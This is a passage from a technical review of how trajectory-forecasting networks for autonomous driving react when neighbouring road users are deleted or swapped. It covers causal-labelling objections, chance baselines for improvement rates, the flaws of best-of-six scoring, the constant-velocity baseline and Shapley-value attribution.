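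For example, suppose a network's paths all run straight ahead for 80 m before a deletion and 60 m after it. They touch 160 squares before and 120 after. All 120 were among the original 160, so the overlap is 120/160, or 0.75. The measure ignores the confidences, and it reflects speed only where a slower path ends sooner.

On this measure too, deleting a few non-causal neighbours changed the networks' predictions least, while deleting either all the non-causal or all the causal ones changed them much more. This confirms that the changes in minADE reflect real changes in the predictions, but it doesn't show whether the predictions improved.

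Another measure is the smallest distance between any path in one set and any path in the other. Wayformer had the lowest values, 0.014 for non-causal deletions and 0.016 for causal ones. Roelofs and colleagues welcome the low value for non-causal neighbours but note that Wayformer's predictions seem to change less under deletions in general. MultiPath++'s predictions changed more when non-causal neighbours were deleted (0.037) than when causal ones were (0.024). This is the reverse of the desired result, although far more non-causal neighbours were deleted.

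Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a network making no use of information about other road users would be 100% robust, but useless in traffic. They argue that anyone quoting a robustness figure should also say how much the network uses this information. A low score in the Roelofs table therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned to interpret the scene.

### Four explanations

Roelofs and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the changes, one of which is overfitting. They trained MultiPath++ for a million steps, although its error on the validation scenes started to rise after 210,000, and found that overfitted networks were more sensitive to deletions. After the non-causal neighbours were deleted from one example scene, the overfitted version predicted that the target would slow down for no reason.

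More training data also reduced this sensitivity. The relative change for the "All" version of MultiPath++ was 37.0% with a tenth of the data, 28.0% with half, and 25.1% with all of it. The gains were already flattening, so overfitting probably accounts for part of the sensitivity but not for most of what remains.

Overfitting is not a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, though. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of a network that responds to the number of cars in a faraway car park. Such a network would fail even on new scenes from the same streets.

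Distribution shift is another possible explanation. Deleting 87% of the neighbours turns a busy street into a nearly empty one, and the networks may have seen few such scenes in training. This fits the finding that predictions changed more when a larger share of neighbours was missing. It also resembles the MotionCNN result, where removing the road from the input did most of its damage by leaving an unfamiliar blank.

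But the same result would occur if each neighbour had a small, unwarranted influence on the prediction, because deleting more neighbours would remove more of that influence. Comparing intact and altered scenes can't, on its own, distinguish between these explanations. The same ambiguity applies to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which randomly removed vehicles around a network that drives a simulated car, found that the network drove worse, and attributed this to a spurious dependence on the vehicles. Roelofs and colleagues did find that dropping some neighbours during training makes forecasters less sensitive to deletions, which would be expected if unfamiliarity were part of the problem.

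The third explanation is that models may use a shortcut, inferring the road from parked cars. The evidence for this is a few striking scenes. In one, MultiPath++ predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road after the non-causal neighbours were deleted. In another, SceneTransformer predicted an implausibly wide right turn after the stationary cross traffic was deleted.

Deleting every static neighbour raised the average error of MultiPath++ and Wayformer by only 2 to 3%, and lowered that of SceneTransformer. This suggests that the networks infer the road from parked cars only in some scenes. If they did so generally, the deletion should have done serious harm, since parked cars are the ones that line the road. The result isn't conclusive, because the networks could still have inferred the road from the moving neighbours.

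The last explanation is that the routes covered by a network's six guesses depend on the input, so deleting a few cars can make it drop a route. Training rewards the network for getting one guess close to the true path, and it can do that by proposing several speeds along one route instead of several routes. Some of the largest failures happened this way. In one scene the target turned right, and SceneTransformer stopped proposing a right turn once the non-causal neighbours were deleted.

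This would explain why most predictions hardly move while a few change by metres. It would also explain some large improvements, because deleting road users can add the correct route to the predictions as well as remove it. Roelofs and colleagues show a scene in which SceneTransformer's predictions included the correct route, straight on, only after the non-causal neighbours were deleted. They suspect that a car in front of the target had caused the model to miss this route, even though the labellers considered the car irrelevant.

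This kind of case would support Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues' claim that forecasters learn false relationships, but other neighbours were deleted along with that car, so nobody knows which deletion made the difference. The same deletions also produced the implausibly wide right turn, so they improved one of the six guesses and spoiled another. Jost and colleagues later measured the effect of single neighbours, which this experiment could not do.

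Roelofs and colleagues call their evidence initial, and they don't estimate how much of the change each explanation accounts for. The example scenes come from the cases with the largest changes, so they are weak evidence about the typical prediction that moved by a few centimetres.

### Were the deleted neighbours really irrelevant?

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023), Liu, Rahimi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL question whether the deletions left the right answer unchanged. They write in the abstract that they want to "cast doubt" on the benchmark's notion of robustness. In the abstract of the version presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues write only that they "revisit" it.

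They define the causal effect of a set of neighbours $R$ as the distance between two paths of the target, averaged over all time steps:

$$\mathcal{E}_R = \lVert y_{\varnothing} - y_R \rVert$$

$y_{\varnothing}$ is the path that the target takes when all its neighbours are present, and $y_R$ is the path it would have taken without the neighbours in $R$. Nobody can observe $y_R$ in real traffic, because the same moment can't be replayed without those neighbours. Roelofs and colleagues had to assume that $y_R$ equals $y_{\varnothing}$ whenever $R$ contains only neighbours that the labellers left unmarked. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why this assumption may be false.

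The labels leave out indirect influence. In the paper's example, a cyclist affects a bus and the bus affects the target, so the cyclist matters even though the target's driver never reacts to it. In the queue of five cars, suppose the first car starts braking during the recorded second. A good forecaster can predict that the cars behind it, and finally the target, will soon have to brake too. Deleting the four cars that the labellers did not mark removes this warning, so the prediction changes for a good reason, but the benchmark counts the change as a weakness.

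The other objection is that people judged the neighbours one at a time, while the benchmark removes all the non-causal ones together. Several neighbours can matter jointly even if none matters alone. In simulated scenes, Liu and colleagues found that the target often changed its path once two or more non-causal neighbours were missing. Waymo's scenes are often crowded, and in a scene with 32 neighbours, the benchmark would typically remove about 28.

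Roelofs and colleagues had raised this problem about ranking neighbours by software, using the example of two pedestrians in the road. Human labels partly avoid it, because a labeller would probably mark both pedestrians, since the driver is reacting to them. The simulated labels would mark neither, because they come from removing one neighbour at a time. But the labelling instructions said that a neighbour is non-causal if the driver would have driven the same way without it, which, read literally, makes both pedestrians non-causal. The simulation therefore probably overstates the problem for Waymo's labels, though it's hard to know by how much.

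### Simulated scenes with known answers

Liu and colleagues used simulated pedestrians to get the missing path. A standard algorithm called ORCA steers each one towards its goal while avoiding collisions with others. Rerunning a scene with one pedestrian removed shows exactly how that pedestrian affected the others.

They changed the algorithm so that each pedestrian reacts only to others who are, or recently were, nearby and within a 210-degree field of view. They also made some pedestrians follow others, so that more neighbours would have no effect or only an indirect one. They generated 20,000 training scenes and 2,000 test scenes, each with about 13 pedestrians in an open area.

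Liu and colleagues then sorted the neighbours by their effect on the target's path, presumably measured in metres. A neighbour with an effect below 0.02 is non-causal. One with an effect above 0.1 is directly causal if the target could see it at any point, and indirectly causal otherwise.

A network's own estimate of a neighbour's effect is the distance its prediction moves when that neighbour is removed. The average causal error, or ACE, compares this estimate with the truth for each of the K neighbours:

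$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big|\,\lVert \hat{y}_{\varnothing} - \hat{y}_i\rVert - \mathcal{E}_i\,\Big|$$

where $\hat{y}_{\varnothing}$ is the prediction with everyone present and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction without neighbour $i$. If removing someone really shifts the target's path by 0.5 m and the prediction shifts by 0.2 m, the error is 0.3 m. The formula compares only the sizes of the two shifts. A network that moved its prediction 0.5 m to the left when the target would have gone 0.5 m to the right would get a perfect score.

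Liu and colleagues trained five existing forecasters on these scenes. The first column of results is the ordinary average distance between the predicted and the true path, and the others are causal errors:

| Network | Prediction error | Non-causal neighbours | Directly causal | Indirectly causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-LSTM | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 |
| S-LSTM | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 |
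| Trajectron++ | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| STGCNN | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| AutoBots | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 |

Errors for causal neighbours are roughly ten times as large as those for non-causal ones, with ratios from about 7 to 24. Liu and colleagues conclude that forecasters are already partly robust to losing irrelevant neighbours, and that their main weakness is in handling relevant ones. AutoBots, which they examined more closely, underestimated the effects of causal neighbours, and severely underestimated the indirect effects. One likely reason is that indirectly causal neighbours were rare in the training scenes, averaging about one for every two scenes.

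The tenfold gap is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that ignored its neighbours would also show a gap of this kind. Its prediction would never change when a neighbour was removed, so its error for each neighbour would equal that neighbour's true effect. By definition, this effect is below 0.02 for non-causal neighbours and above 0.1 for causal ones. The network would therefore have a lower error on non-causal neighbours than any of the five networks tested, despite having learned nothing about interaction. The evidence that AutoBots underestimates causal effects is more informative, because it shows that the network reacts too little.

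In these scenes, a network can evidently predict well while misjudging how much one pedestrian affects another. AutoBots makes the best predictions of the five networks but has the largest errors for causal neighbours.

### How much of the benchmark survives

The two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only a few non-causal neighbours, the error changed by between 0.023 and 0.103 m, depending on the network. In the simulation, removing a single non-causal neighbour also shifted the predictions by a few hundredths. The scenes and measures differ, so the results are only loosely comparable, but both experiments suggest that removing a few irrelevant neighbours has little effect on forecasters. The groups disagree about what happens when dozens are removed at once.

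The simulation doesn't settle whether the networks overreact, as Roelofs and colleagues believe. Liu and colleagues showed that the target's true path changes when several non-causal pedestrians are missing, but they measured the networks' reactions to only one removal at a time. The decisive experiment would be to remove all the non-causal pedestrians together and see whether the predictions change by more than the true path does. The main test scenes average only 1.3 non-causal neighbours each, which leaves little scope for this, but Liu and colleagues also built denser scenes with more than nine. They mention group-level effects as a subject for future research.

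The simulation also differs from a city street in having no lanes, parked cars or map, so a network trained on it couldn't learn to infer the road from parked cars even if it were prone to do so. Most neighbours in the simulation are causal, whereas most in Waymo's scenes are not.

The simulated pedestrians follow a fixed rule, so any change in a path between two runs comes from the removal, and the causal effects are exact. The fixed rule also makes the forecasting task unlike the real one, in which the same situation can lead to different futures because drivers differ. ORCA doesn't imitate real pedestrians well. On a standard set of recordings of people walking, its average error was 1.28 m, compared with 0.51 m for AutoBots. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the field of view may have produced some unnatural paths.

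Their objections weaken the claim that every change in a prediction is a mistake. Some of the deleted cars must have influenced the target through others, so the measured change of 25 to 38% includes an unknown number of reasonable reactions. But indirect influence can't justify predicting a right turn in the middle of a straight road, because removing a car wouldn't make that turn possible.

The objections also don't explain the improvements. If the labellers missed neighbours that mattered, the driver would have taken a different path without them. Deleting those neighbours should then move a good forecaster's prediction away from the recorded path and tend to worsen its score, yet 43.0% of predictions scored better after a deletion. The worsening should be strongest when the deleted neighbours are the ones the labellers did consider causal, but 42.7% of predictions still scored better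 in that case.

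## How often would predictions improve by chance?

Since 43% of predictions improved whether or not the deleted neighbours had mattered to the driver, we may learn little about neighbours from this figure. To interpret it, we need to know what share of predictions would improve if a deletion nudged each one in a random direction. Neither Roelofs and colleagues nor Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues report this rate. The calculation below is new and doesn't come from any published work.

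### A baseline for random shifts

Let $e$ be the error of a prediction, the arrow from the true position to the predicted one. Suppose that errors are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$ in every direction. Degrading the input then shifts the prediction by a distance $d$ in a direction $u$ that has nothing to do with the error. The prediction improves if the new error is shorter than the old one:

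$$\lVert e + d\,u\rVert^2 < \lVert e\rVert^2$$

$$\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2d\,(e\cdot u) + d^2 < 0$$

$$\Longleftrightarrow\quad e\cdot u < -\tfrac{d}{2}$$

The quantity $e\cdot u$ is the part of the error that lies along the shift, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The chance of improvement is therefore

$$P(\text{improvement}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In words, the shift has to point towards the true position, and that position has to be more than half a shift away, or the prediction overshoots and ends up further off on the other side. Small shifts rarely overshoot, so they improve almost half of all predictions. The rate is 46% for a shift of 0.2s, 31% for a shift of s and 16% for a shift of 2s.

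A rate of 43% needs a shift of only about 0.35s. The distances that Roelofs and colleagues measured for MultiPath++ can be used to check roughly whether the shifts were that small. If the errors and shifts lie along the road, as they do when a network misjudges a car's speed, the average size of a normal error is 0.80s. The average error on intact scenes was 0.376 m, so s is about 0.47 m. Deleting all non-causal neighbours changed the error by 0.141 m on average, which takes a shift of about 0.15 m, or 0.32s. With these values, the random-shift model predicts that 44% of predictions improve and that the average error rises to 0.395 m, compared with measured values of 43.0% and 0.395 m.

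The same calculation for all four deletions gives:

| Neighbours deleted | Improved, measured | Improved, by chance | Average error afterwards, measured | Average error afterwards, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causal | 42.7% | 43% | 0.425 m | 0.399 m |
| All non-causal | 43.0% | 44% | 0.395 m | 0.395 m |
| Non-causal, as many as causal | 49.6% | 47% | 0.378 m | 0.379 m |
| All static | 51.0% | 46% | 0.387 m | 0.384 m |

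Under these assumptions, deleting the non-causal neighbours looks just like adding noise. As expected, deleting the causal ones does more harm, raising the average error by 0.049 m instead of the 0.023 m that noise would cause. This extra harm doesn't show in the share of predictions that improve, which is almost exactly the chance rate.

The agreement depends on the errors lying along the road. If they were equally large in all directions, the same measurements would imply a chance rate of about 35% and an average error of 0.43 m, and deleting the non-causal neighbours would have done less harm than noise. Real errors are probably somewhere in between, though they lie mostly along the road for a car that keeps to its lane. The model also treats all scenes alike, but that matters less, because the results stay the same if hard scenes have larger errors and proportionally larger shifts.

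### Rates above one half

A shift unrelated to the error can't improve more than half of all predictions, so the 51.0% for static neighbours must have some other cause, though the excess is small. Knoche and colleagues report about 44,000 scenes in Waymo's validation set. If these were independent, 51.0% would be about four standard errors above 50%. But Waymo cut the scenes from 20-second drives as overlapping windows, so the same row of parked cars can count several times. If each drive supplied five scenes whose predictions always improved or worsened together, the excess would be just under two standard errors.

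Overlap is too weak to explain the larger gap between 51.0% and the 46% in the table. The deletions may have mainly disturbed predictions that were already far off. Predictions in most scenes would then hardly change, and their chance rate would be close to one half. A small bias in the network could also explain the gap. If the network predicted slightly too low a speed in most scenes, any change that made its predictions slightly faster would improve most of them, whether or not the parked cars had caused the bias. The scoring can also raise the rate, as the second example below shows.

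All these rates assume that the researcher decides what to delete without looking at the result. Someone who picks the neighbour whose removal brings the prediction closest to the true path will find improvements far more often.

Even a large majority of improved predictions is compatible with a worse average. Here are five invented scenes:

| Scene | Error with intact input | Error with degraded input | Change |
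|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0.9 m | −0.1 m |
| 2 | 0.8 m | 0.7 m | −0.1 m |
| 3 | 1.2 m | 1.1 m | −0.1 m |
| 4 | 0.6 m | 0.5 m | −0.1 m |
| 5 | 0.9 m | 2.9 m | +2.0 m |
| Average | 0.90 m | 1.22 m | +0.32 m |

Four of the five predictions improve, but the average error rises by more than a third, and the fifth prediction is the one that could cause an accident. Deleting static neighbours had a similar but milder effect on MultiPath++. Slightly more than half of its predictions improved, but its average error rose.

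### How best-of-six scoring can reward a worse forecast

Because minADE scores only the proposed path closest to the true one, it can fall when corrupted input makes a network less certain. Suppose that in five similar scenes a cyclist rides straight along a wide lane, each time at a different distance from its centre. The network proposes three paths parallel to the lane, with equal confidence. With intact input, one path follows the centre and the others run 0.25 m to either side, and the probability distribution around each path has a standard deviation of 0.75 m. Deleting the lane edges from the input moves the outer paths to 1.25 m from the centre and doubles the standard deviation to 1.5 m.

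| Cyclist's true position | Nearest path, intact input | Nearest path, degraded input |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m left | 0.75 m away | 0.25 m away |
| 0.5 m left | 0.25 m away | 0.50 m away |
| Centre | 0 m away | 0 m away |
| 0.5 m right | 0.25 m away | 0.50 m away |
| 1.0 m right | 0.75 m away | 0.25 m away |
| minADE | 0.40 m | 0.30 m |
| Average NLL of the position | 1.08 | 1.61 |

Deleting the lane edges improves minADE by a quarter, although the forecast now contains less information about where the cyclist will ride. The lost information raises the NLL by 0.53, which means the degraded forecast typically puts about 40% less probability density on the true position.

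NLL can do this because it is a proper score, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Overstating or understating the uncertainty therefore makes NLL worse on average. Overstating the uncertainty somewhat improves minADE, but overstating it too much does not. If the outer paths were 2.5 m from the centre, minADE would rise to 0.60 m.

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, worked out how much a forecaster should exaggerate the spread of its guesses if it draws N random paths and is scored only on the closest. They proved that, for large N, the forecast with the lowest expected error has a density roughly proportional to the square root of the true one. For a normal distribution, this means a spread about 41% too wide. The wider spread helps because another guess where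 guesses are already dense hardly reduces the error, while a guess in a sparse region occasionally prevents a very large one. When they drew 256 samples from wider and narrower versions of a normal distribution, the square-root version scored best.

The result applies only loosely to the deletion experiments, because the best forecast exaggerates the spread less when there are fewer guesses, and because most forecasters are designed to select their six paths rather than draw them at random. Still, it means that wider forecasts, as well as better ones, can lower minADE. Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting the likelihood of the true path alongside the best-of-N error.

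Others have criticised the score for related reasons. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that it becomes more biased as the number of paths grows and can give deceptively low errors. *Vision-based Multi-future Trajectory Prediction* (2023) calls the procedure an information leak, because it uses the true path to choose which prediction to score. A model can therefore propose paths that break social rules without hurting its score, provided another path is close to the true one. For models that draw their paths at random, *Social-Implicit* (2022) adds that repeating the scoring several times can produce a result 1 cm better than a rival's. The average rise in the non-causal deletion experiment was only about 2 cm, though MultiPath++ was scored on its top six paths, not on fresh random draws.

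Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, tested a forecaster called Social-STGCNN on real recordings of pedestrians. When they withheld all information about neighbours, its minADE stayed at 0.45, but its NLL worsened from −1.05 to −0.95. (NLL is negative when the density exceeds one.) Measuring only minADE would have missed this decline.

Best-of-six errors can also rank networks in the wrong order. Knoche and colleagues trained one network to bring its best path close to the truth and another to minimise NLL at each time step. The first had the lower minFDE on the paths the networks output directly, 1.05 m against 1.22 m. But when the researchers chose the best six paths from each network's full distribution, the NLL network had the lower minFDE, 1.02 m against 1.08 m.

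NLL also has weaknesses. Some models output only a few sampled paths, so computing NLL requires estimating a density from them. *Social-Implicit* points out that with few samples, the estimate is sensitive to how the samples are smoothed. Like minADE, NLL will also improve by luck in many individual scenes, so only its average is informative. It also ignores the consequences of errors. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, note that predictions with equal displacement or likelihood scores can lead a planner to vastly different decisions.

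### Why a blank is not neutral

The random-shift model assumes that degrading an input shifts the prediction. One reason it can shift is that the degraded input is unfamiliar to the network, which caused most of the loss of accuracy when the road was removed from MotionCNN's input. Hooker and colleagues argue that a blank counts as uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Otherwise, the network's response to the blank may be unrelated to what the driver did next.

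Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the problem with artificial data in which they knew which inputs mattered. They generated 16 inputs, of which only four depended on the quantity that decided the answer. All 16 also contained a shared random disturbance. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. A simple linear model quickly lost accuracy, even though it still had all four informative inputs. When they retrained the model after each removal, it lost no accuracy until 75% of the inputs were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

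The original model had probably used the 12 other inputs to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the informative inputs. This is statistically sound, and those 12 were irrelevant only in the sense that none of them depended on the answer. A forecaster could use a non-causal neighbour in the same way.

Retraining a network without an input avoids testing it on unfamiliar data, but it produces a different network. The original may have relied on the input even if the new one does well without it. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" when researchers use retraining to compare interpretability techniques. This bias matters less for motion forecasting, where researchers remove whole objects or the whole road and don't have to rank individual pixels.

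### Swapping an input instead of removing it

An important input can look unimportant even when the model is perfectly retrained without it. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) shows this with two signals, X and Y, that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, Y copies the previous value of X and X copies the previous value of Y, with occasional errors. Y therefore nearly always equals its own value two steps earlier, and a model can predict it well without receiving X. With an error rate of 1%, the paper's formulas show that adding X to the past of Y provides only 0.06 bits of information, even though Y gets its value directly from X.

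Similarly, when one car follows another closely, the follower's recent speed reflects what the leader has been doing. Removing the leader from the input may therefore make a forecaster only slightly less accurate, even though the leader largely determines how the follower drives.

Janzing and colleagues propose randomising an input instead of excluding it. In their example, they shuffle the recorded values of X so that Y receives one from a random other case. Y then no longer follows the real X, and the measured strength of X's influence on Y is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. The equivalent for a forecaster is to replace a neighbour with one from another scene, which keeps the number of road users the same, so a busy street doesn't turn into an empty one.

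In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue against choosing replacement values to fit the remaining inputs, which here would mean swapping in a neighbour that suits the rest of the scene. In their example, a function returns its first input and ignores the second, but the two inputs are always equal in the data. Replacing the first input with a value that fits the second makes the second seem to determine the output, so it gets half of the credit. The second correctly gets no credit if the missing value is drawn from the whole dataset regardless of the other input.

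However, random replacements can create impossible scenes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Replacing only one of them produces combinations that never occurred in training, for which the model's output may be meaningless. A car from another scene could similarly end up inside a building or on top of another car. Swapping therefore replaces one kind of unfamiliar input with another, and it will work best where the replacement is plausible.

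Makansi and colleagues tried both methods on a forecaster for basketball players. They removed each player in one test and substituted random players from other games in the other, averaging over several replacements. Both methods led to the same conclusions, and removing players took less computation. But a basketball court has no lanes or parked cars, and a player can be almost anywhere on it, so the two methods may not agree on city streets.

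### Tests that separate a shortcut from noise

The easiest useful test estimates the chance rate from the data instead of from a formula. One measures how the deletion moved the six paths in each scene, then shifts each scene's intact prediction by the movement from a similar scene. These shifts have the same sizes as the real ones but are unrelated to what the driver in that scene did. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, and it keeps the best-of-six scoring.

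The table sets out what the results of this and five other tests would mean:

| Test | Points to noise or unfamiliar input | Points to a misleading input |
|---|---|---|
| Random shifts of matched size | As many predictions improve as with the real deletion | Clearly fewer improve than with the real deletion |
| Several training seeds | Different scenes improve with each seed | The same scenes improve with nearly every seed |
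| Average NLL, a proper score | It gets worse when the input is missing | It gets better when the input is missing |
| Retraining without the input | The new network recovers the loss but does no better than the original did with the input | The new network beats the original, especially under changed conditions |
| Swapping instead of deleting | Predictions change much less after a swap than after a deletion | Predictions improve after a swap as well |
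| Scenes with known counterfactuals | The prediction moves only as far as the true path does | The prediction moves although the true path stays the same |

Agreement between seeds shows that the networks respond to a deletion in the same way, but the matched shifts are needed to show whether that response tends to be right. If five networks each improved in 43% of scenes independently, only 1.5% of scenes would improve in all five. But the networks are all scored against the same driver, so their improvements are not independent. If every network predicts a higher speed after a deletion, they will all improve wherever the driver happened to go fast.

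An improvement in average NLL would be stronger evidence, since a network that used an input properly should not do better without it. But if the original forecasts were overconfident, anything that widened them would help, so one should first correct their width on separate data. Retraining without the input has the opposite problem, because a network that does just as well may have found the same information elsewhere, as in the example of the two signals.

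Only known counterfactuals show directly whether a change in the prediction was a mistake, and for now they exist only in simulation, as with the artificial pedestrians of Liu and colleagues. The other tests work on recorded traffic. Two of them, the matched shifts and the NLL, need only the predictions that a deletion experiment has already produced.

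## Do forecasters use other road users at all?

Deleting a neighbour can affect a prediction only if the forecaster uses neighbours. Around 2020, two studies found that many forecasters hardly did. These forecasters often had components for modelling interactions, but they predicted about as well from the target's own past alone.

### A straight line against neural networks

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared neural networks with the constant-velocity baseline, which repeats a pedestrian's last step twelve times. They used the ETH and UCY datasets, which together contain video recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each forecaster received 3.2 seconds of past movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. They trained the networks on four of the places and tested them on the fifth.

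Some of the networks propose 20 paths, of which only the closest counts. To compete with these, the group gave the baseline 20 guesses too, by turning its straight line through random angles with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. These are the average errors in metres:

| Forecaster | Guesses | All five places | Hotel | Other four places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
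| RED | 1 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| SR-LSTM | 1 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 1 | 0.99 | 2.91 | 0.51 |
| Constant velocity, random angles | 20 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Social GAN | 20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| SoPhie | 20 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The baseline has the lowest overall error with either number of guesses, but its lead over the best networks comes almost entirely from the Hotel scene. In the other four scenes, it is level with RED and Social GAN. That is still a poor result for the networks, since the baseline uses only the last step.

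Hotel was difficult because most people there walk up or down the picture, while in the other places they mostly walk across it. Schöller and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned the usual direction of travel. To test this, they retrained RED and a simple feed-forward network. With raw positions as input, both had an error of 1.59 m at Hotel. The error fell to 0.45 m when the networks received steps instead of positions and so could no longer link parts of the picture to kinds of movement. Also rotating the training paths at random reduced it to 0.30 m, close to the baseline's 0.27 m.

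This is clearly a shortcut, because the usual direction of travel helped in the training places and failed in a new one, much like the network that told stars from moons by their position. The group checked for overfitting on a random tenth of the training data that it had set aside and found none, as one would expect if the paths set aside followed the same usual direction. Forecasters that rotate each scene to the target's heading avoid this shortcut.

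### One step of history and no neighbours

With the direction problem mostly fixed, Schöller and colleagues retrained the two networks on shorter and shorter histories, down to a single step, to test what else they needed. The feed-forward network's error fell from 0.42 to 0.41 m and RED's from 0.41 to 0.40 m. Both already relied mainly on the latest step, and the earlier steps were so similar to it that they added little.

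The group then compared networks that received no neighbours with networks that also received either the past or the true future of the 12 nearest ones:

| Network | No neighbours | Neighbours' past | Neighbours' true future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.42 m | 0.47 m | 0.44 m |
| RED | 0.41 m | 0.45 m | 0.44 m |

Each version of the model was trained from scratch, so the differences can't be due to blanked-out inputs that it hadn't been trained on. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions between pedestrians are too complex to predict from past movement and probably have little effect on most paths.

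The second part of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Knowing where everyone else will walk can't make a pedestrian's path harder to predict, because a network could always ignore that information. The errors must therefore be higher because the networks didn't learn during training to ignore what they couldn't use. A network that handles extra inputs this badly could also miss real interactions, particularly with fewer than 2,000 pedestrians to learn from. In one scene, the feed-forward network predicted a path straight into people who were standing still, even though it had received their future positions.

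Later designs did not clearly overcome the problem. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, tested five networks on the same recordings. With 20 guesses, the best of them, AgentFormer, had an error of 0.233 m. With one guess, none beat constant velocity, which had an error of 0.52 m. The closest was Trajectron++, a network that represents the people in a scene as a graph, with 0.555 m. (The baseline's error is higher than in the earlier study, probably in part because Schöller and colleagues also scored paths that ended after only a few steps.)

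Uhlemann and colleagues attribute the constant-velocity baseline's success largely to people who stand still. The networks tended to predict that these people would walk off, while the baseline gave them a velocity of zero and kept them in place. The networks did better than the baseline when they had 20 guesses, but that comparison favours them because the baseline had only one. AgentFormer's mechanism for modelling interactions with neighbours had little or no effect on its accuracy, and Social GAN did slightly better without its own.

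These results don't show that a straight-line forecast is good enough for traffic. For vehicles in Waymo's data, the baseline's error was about four times that of a network that made six guesses without context. Uhlemann and colleagues also expect the baseline to do much worse in complex traffic. Schöller (2022), in *Robust and Probabilistic Motion Prediction for Intelligent Infrastructure Systems*, argues that vehicle interactions should be easier to learn than pedestrian ones. Two people on a collision course adjust their speed a little or turn their shoulders, which barely changes their paths. A lane is hardly wider than a car, so when one car brakes, the car behind has to brake or overtake. The same thesis presents a newer network that predicts pedestrians better than the constant-velocity baseline with random angles, which had beaten earlier networks.

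### How Shapley values divide the credit

Makansi and colleagues wanted to know how much each input contributes to a forecaster's accuracy. Deleting one neighbour from the full scene can't always show this, because another neighbour may carry the same information. They therefore used Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In a forecaster, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the accuracy of the prediction. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

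$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\Big(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\Big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any combination that leaves out $i$, and $\nu(S)$ is the network's score when it receives only $S$. The bracket is the change in the score when $i$ joins the combination. The fraction in front averages these changes over all combinations of the same size, and then over all sizes. If $\nu$ is the error with a minus sign, a positive value means that the input helps.

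For example, suppose the target follows car A, which follows car B, and both cars are braking. The target's past is always in the input, and the network has these errors:

| Neighbours in the input | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 m |
| A only | 1.0 m |
| B only | 2.0 m |
| A and B | 1.0 m |

Adding A first lowers the error by 2.0 m, and adding it after B lowers it by 1.0 m, so A's Shapley value is 1.5 m. Adding B first lowers the error by 1.0 m, but adding it after A doesn't change the error, so B's value is 0.5 m. The two values add up to 2.0 m, the whole improvement from having both neighbours. Deleting B from the full scene would have suggested that the network didn't use B at all.

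The drawback is the amount of computation. Each extra neighbour doubles the number of combinations, and 32 neighbours give more than four billion. Jost and colleagues describe an approximation that needs less computation because it adds the neighbours in only a random sample of the possible orders.

### Measuring what neighbours contribute

Researchers often apply Shapley values to a model's output to measure how much an input changes the prediction. Makansi and colleagues applied them to the error instead, using negative log-likelihood where the network provides probabilities, to measure whether the input improved the prediction. Calculating the error requires the recorded future, so a neighbour's value in a single scene depends partly on what the target happened to do.

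The forecasters they examined treat a scene as a graph, with a link from each neighbour to the target. To drop a neighbour, the group cut its link. A forecaster can't work without a target, so they replaced the target's past with the record of someone standing still. Even the constant-velocity baseline would do badly if given a motionless record for a walking person, so the past was bound to get a large share of the credit. The neighbours' contributions are more informative.

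To summarise these contributions, the group defined a social interaction score. In each scene they took the highest Shapley value among the neighbours, and then they averaged these maxima over all scenes:

$$\phi_{\text{social}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j}\ \phi_j\Big]$$

Here $j$ runs over the neighbours in a scene and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenes. The group chose the maximum because usually only a few neighbours matter. Taking the maximum also means noise raises the score. If ten neighbours each helped or harmed the prediction at random, the best of the ten would nearly always have a positive value. A score close to zero is therefore good evidence that a network hardly reacts to its neighbours.

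As a further check, they added a random neighbour from another scene or moment. This neighbour should have nothing to do with the target's future, so if a network uses real neighbours properly, they should contribute clearly more than the random one.

### Streets, a campus and a basketball court

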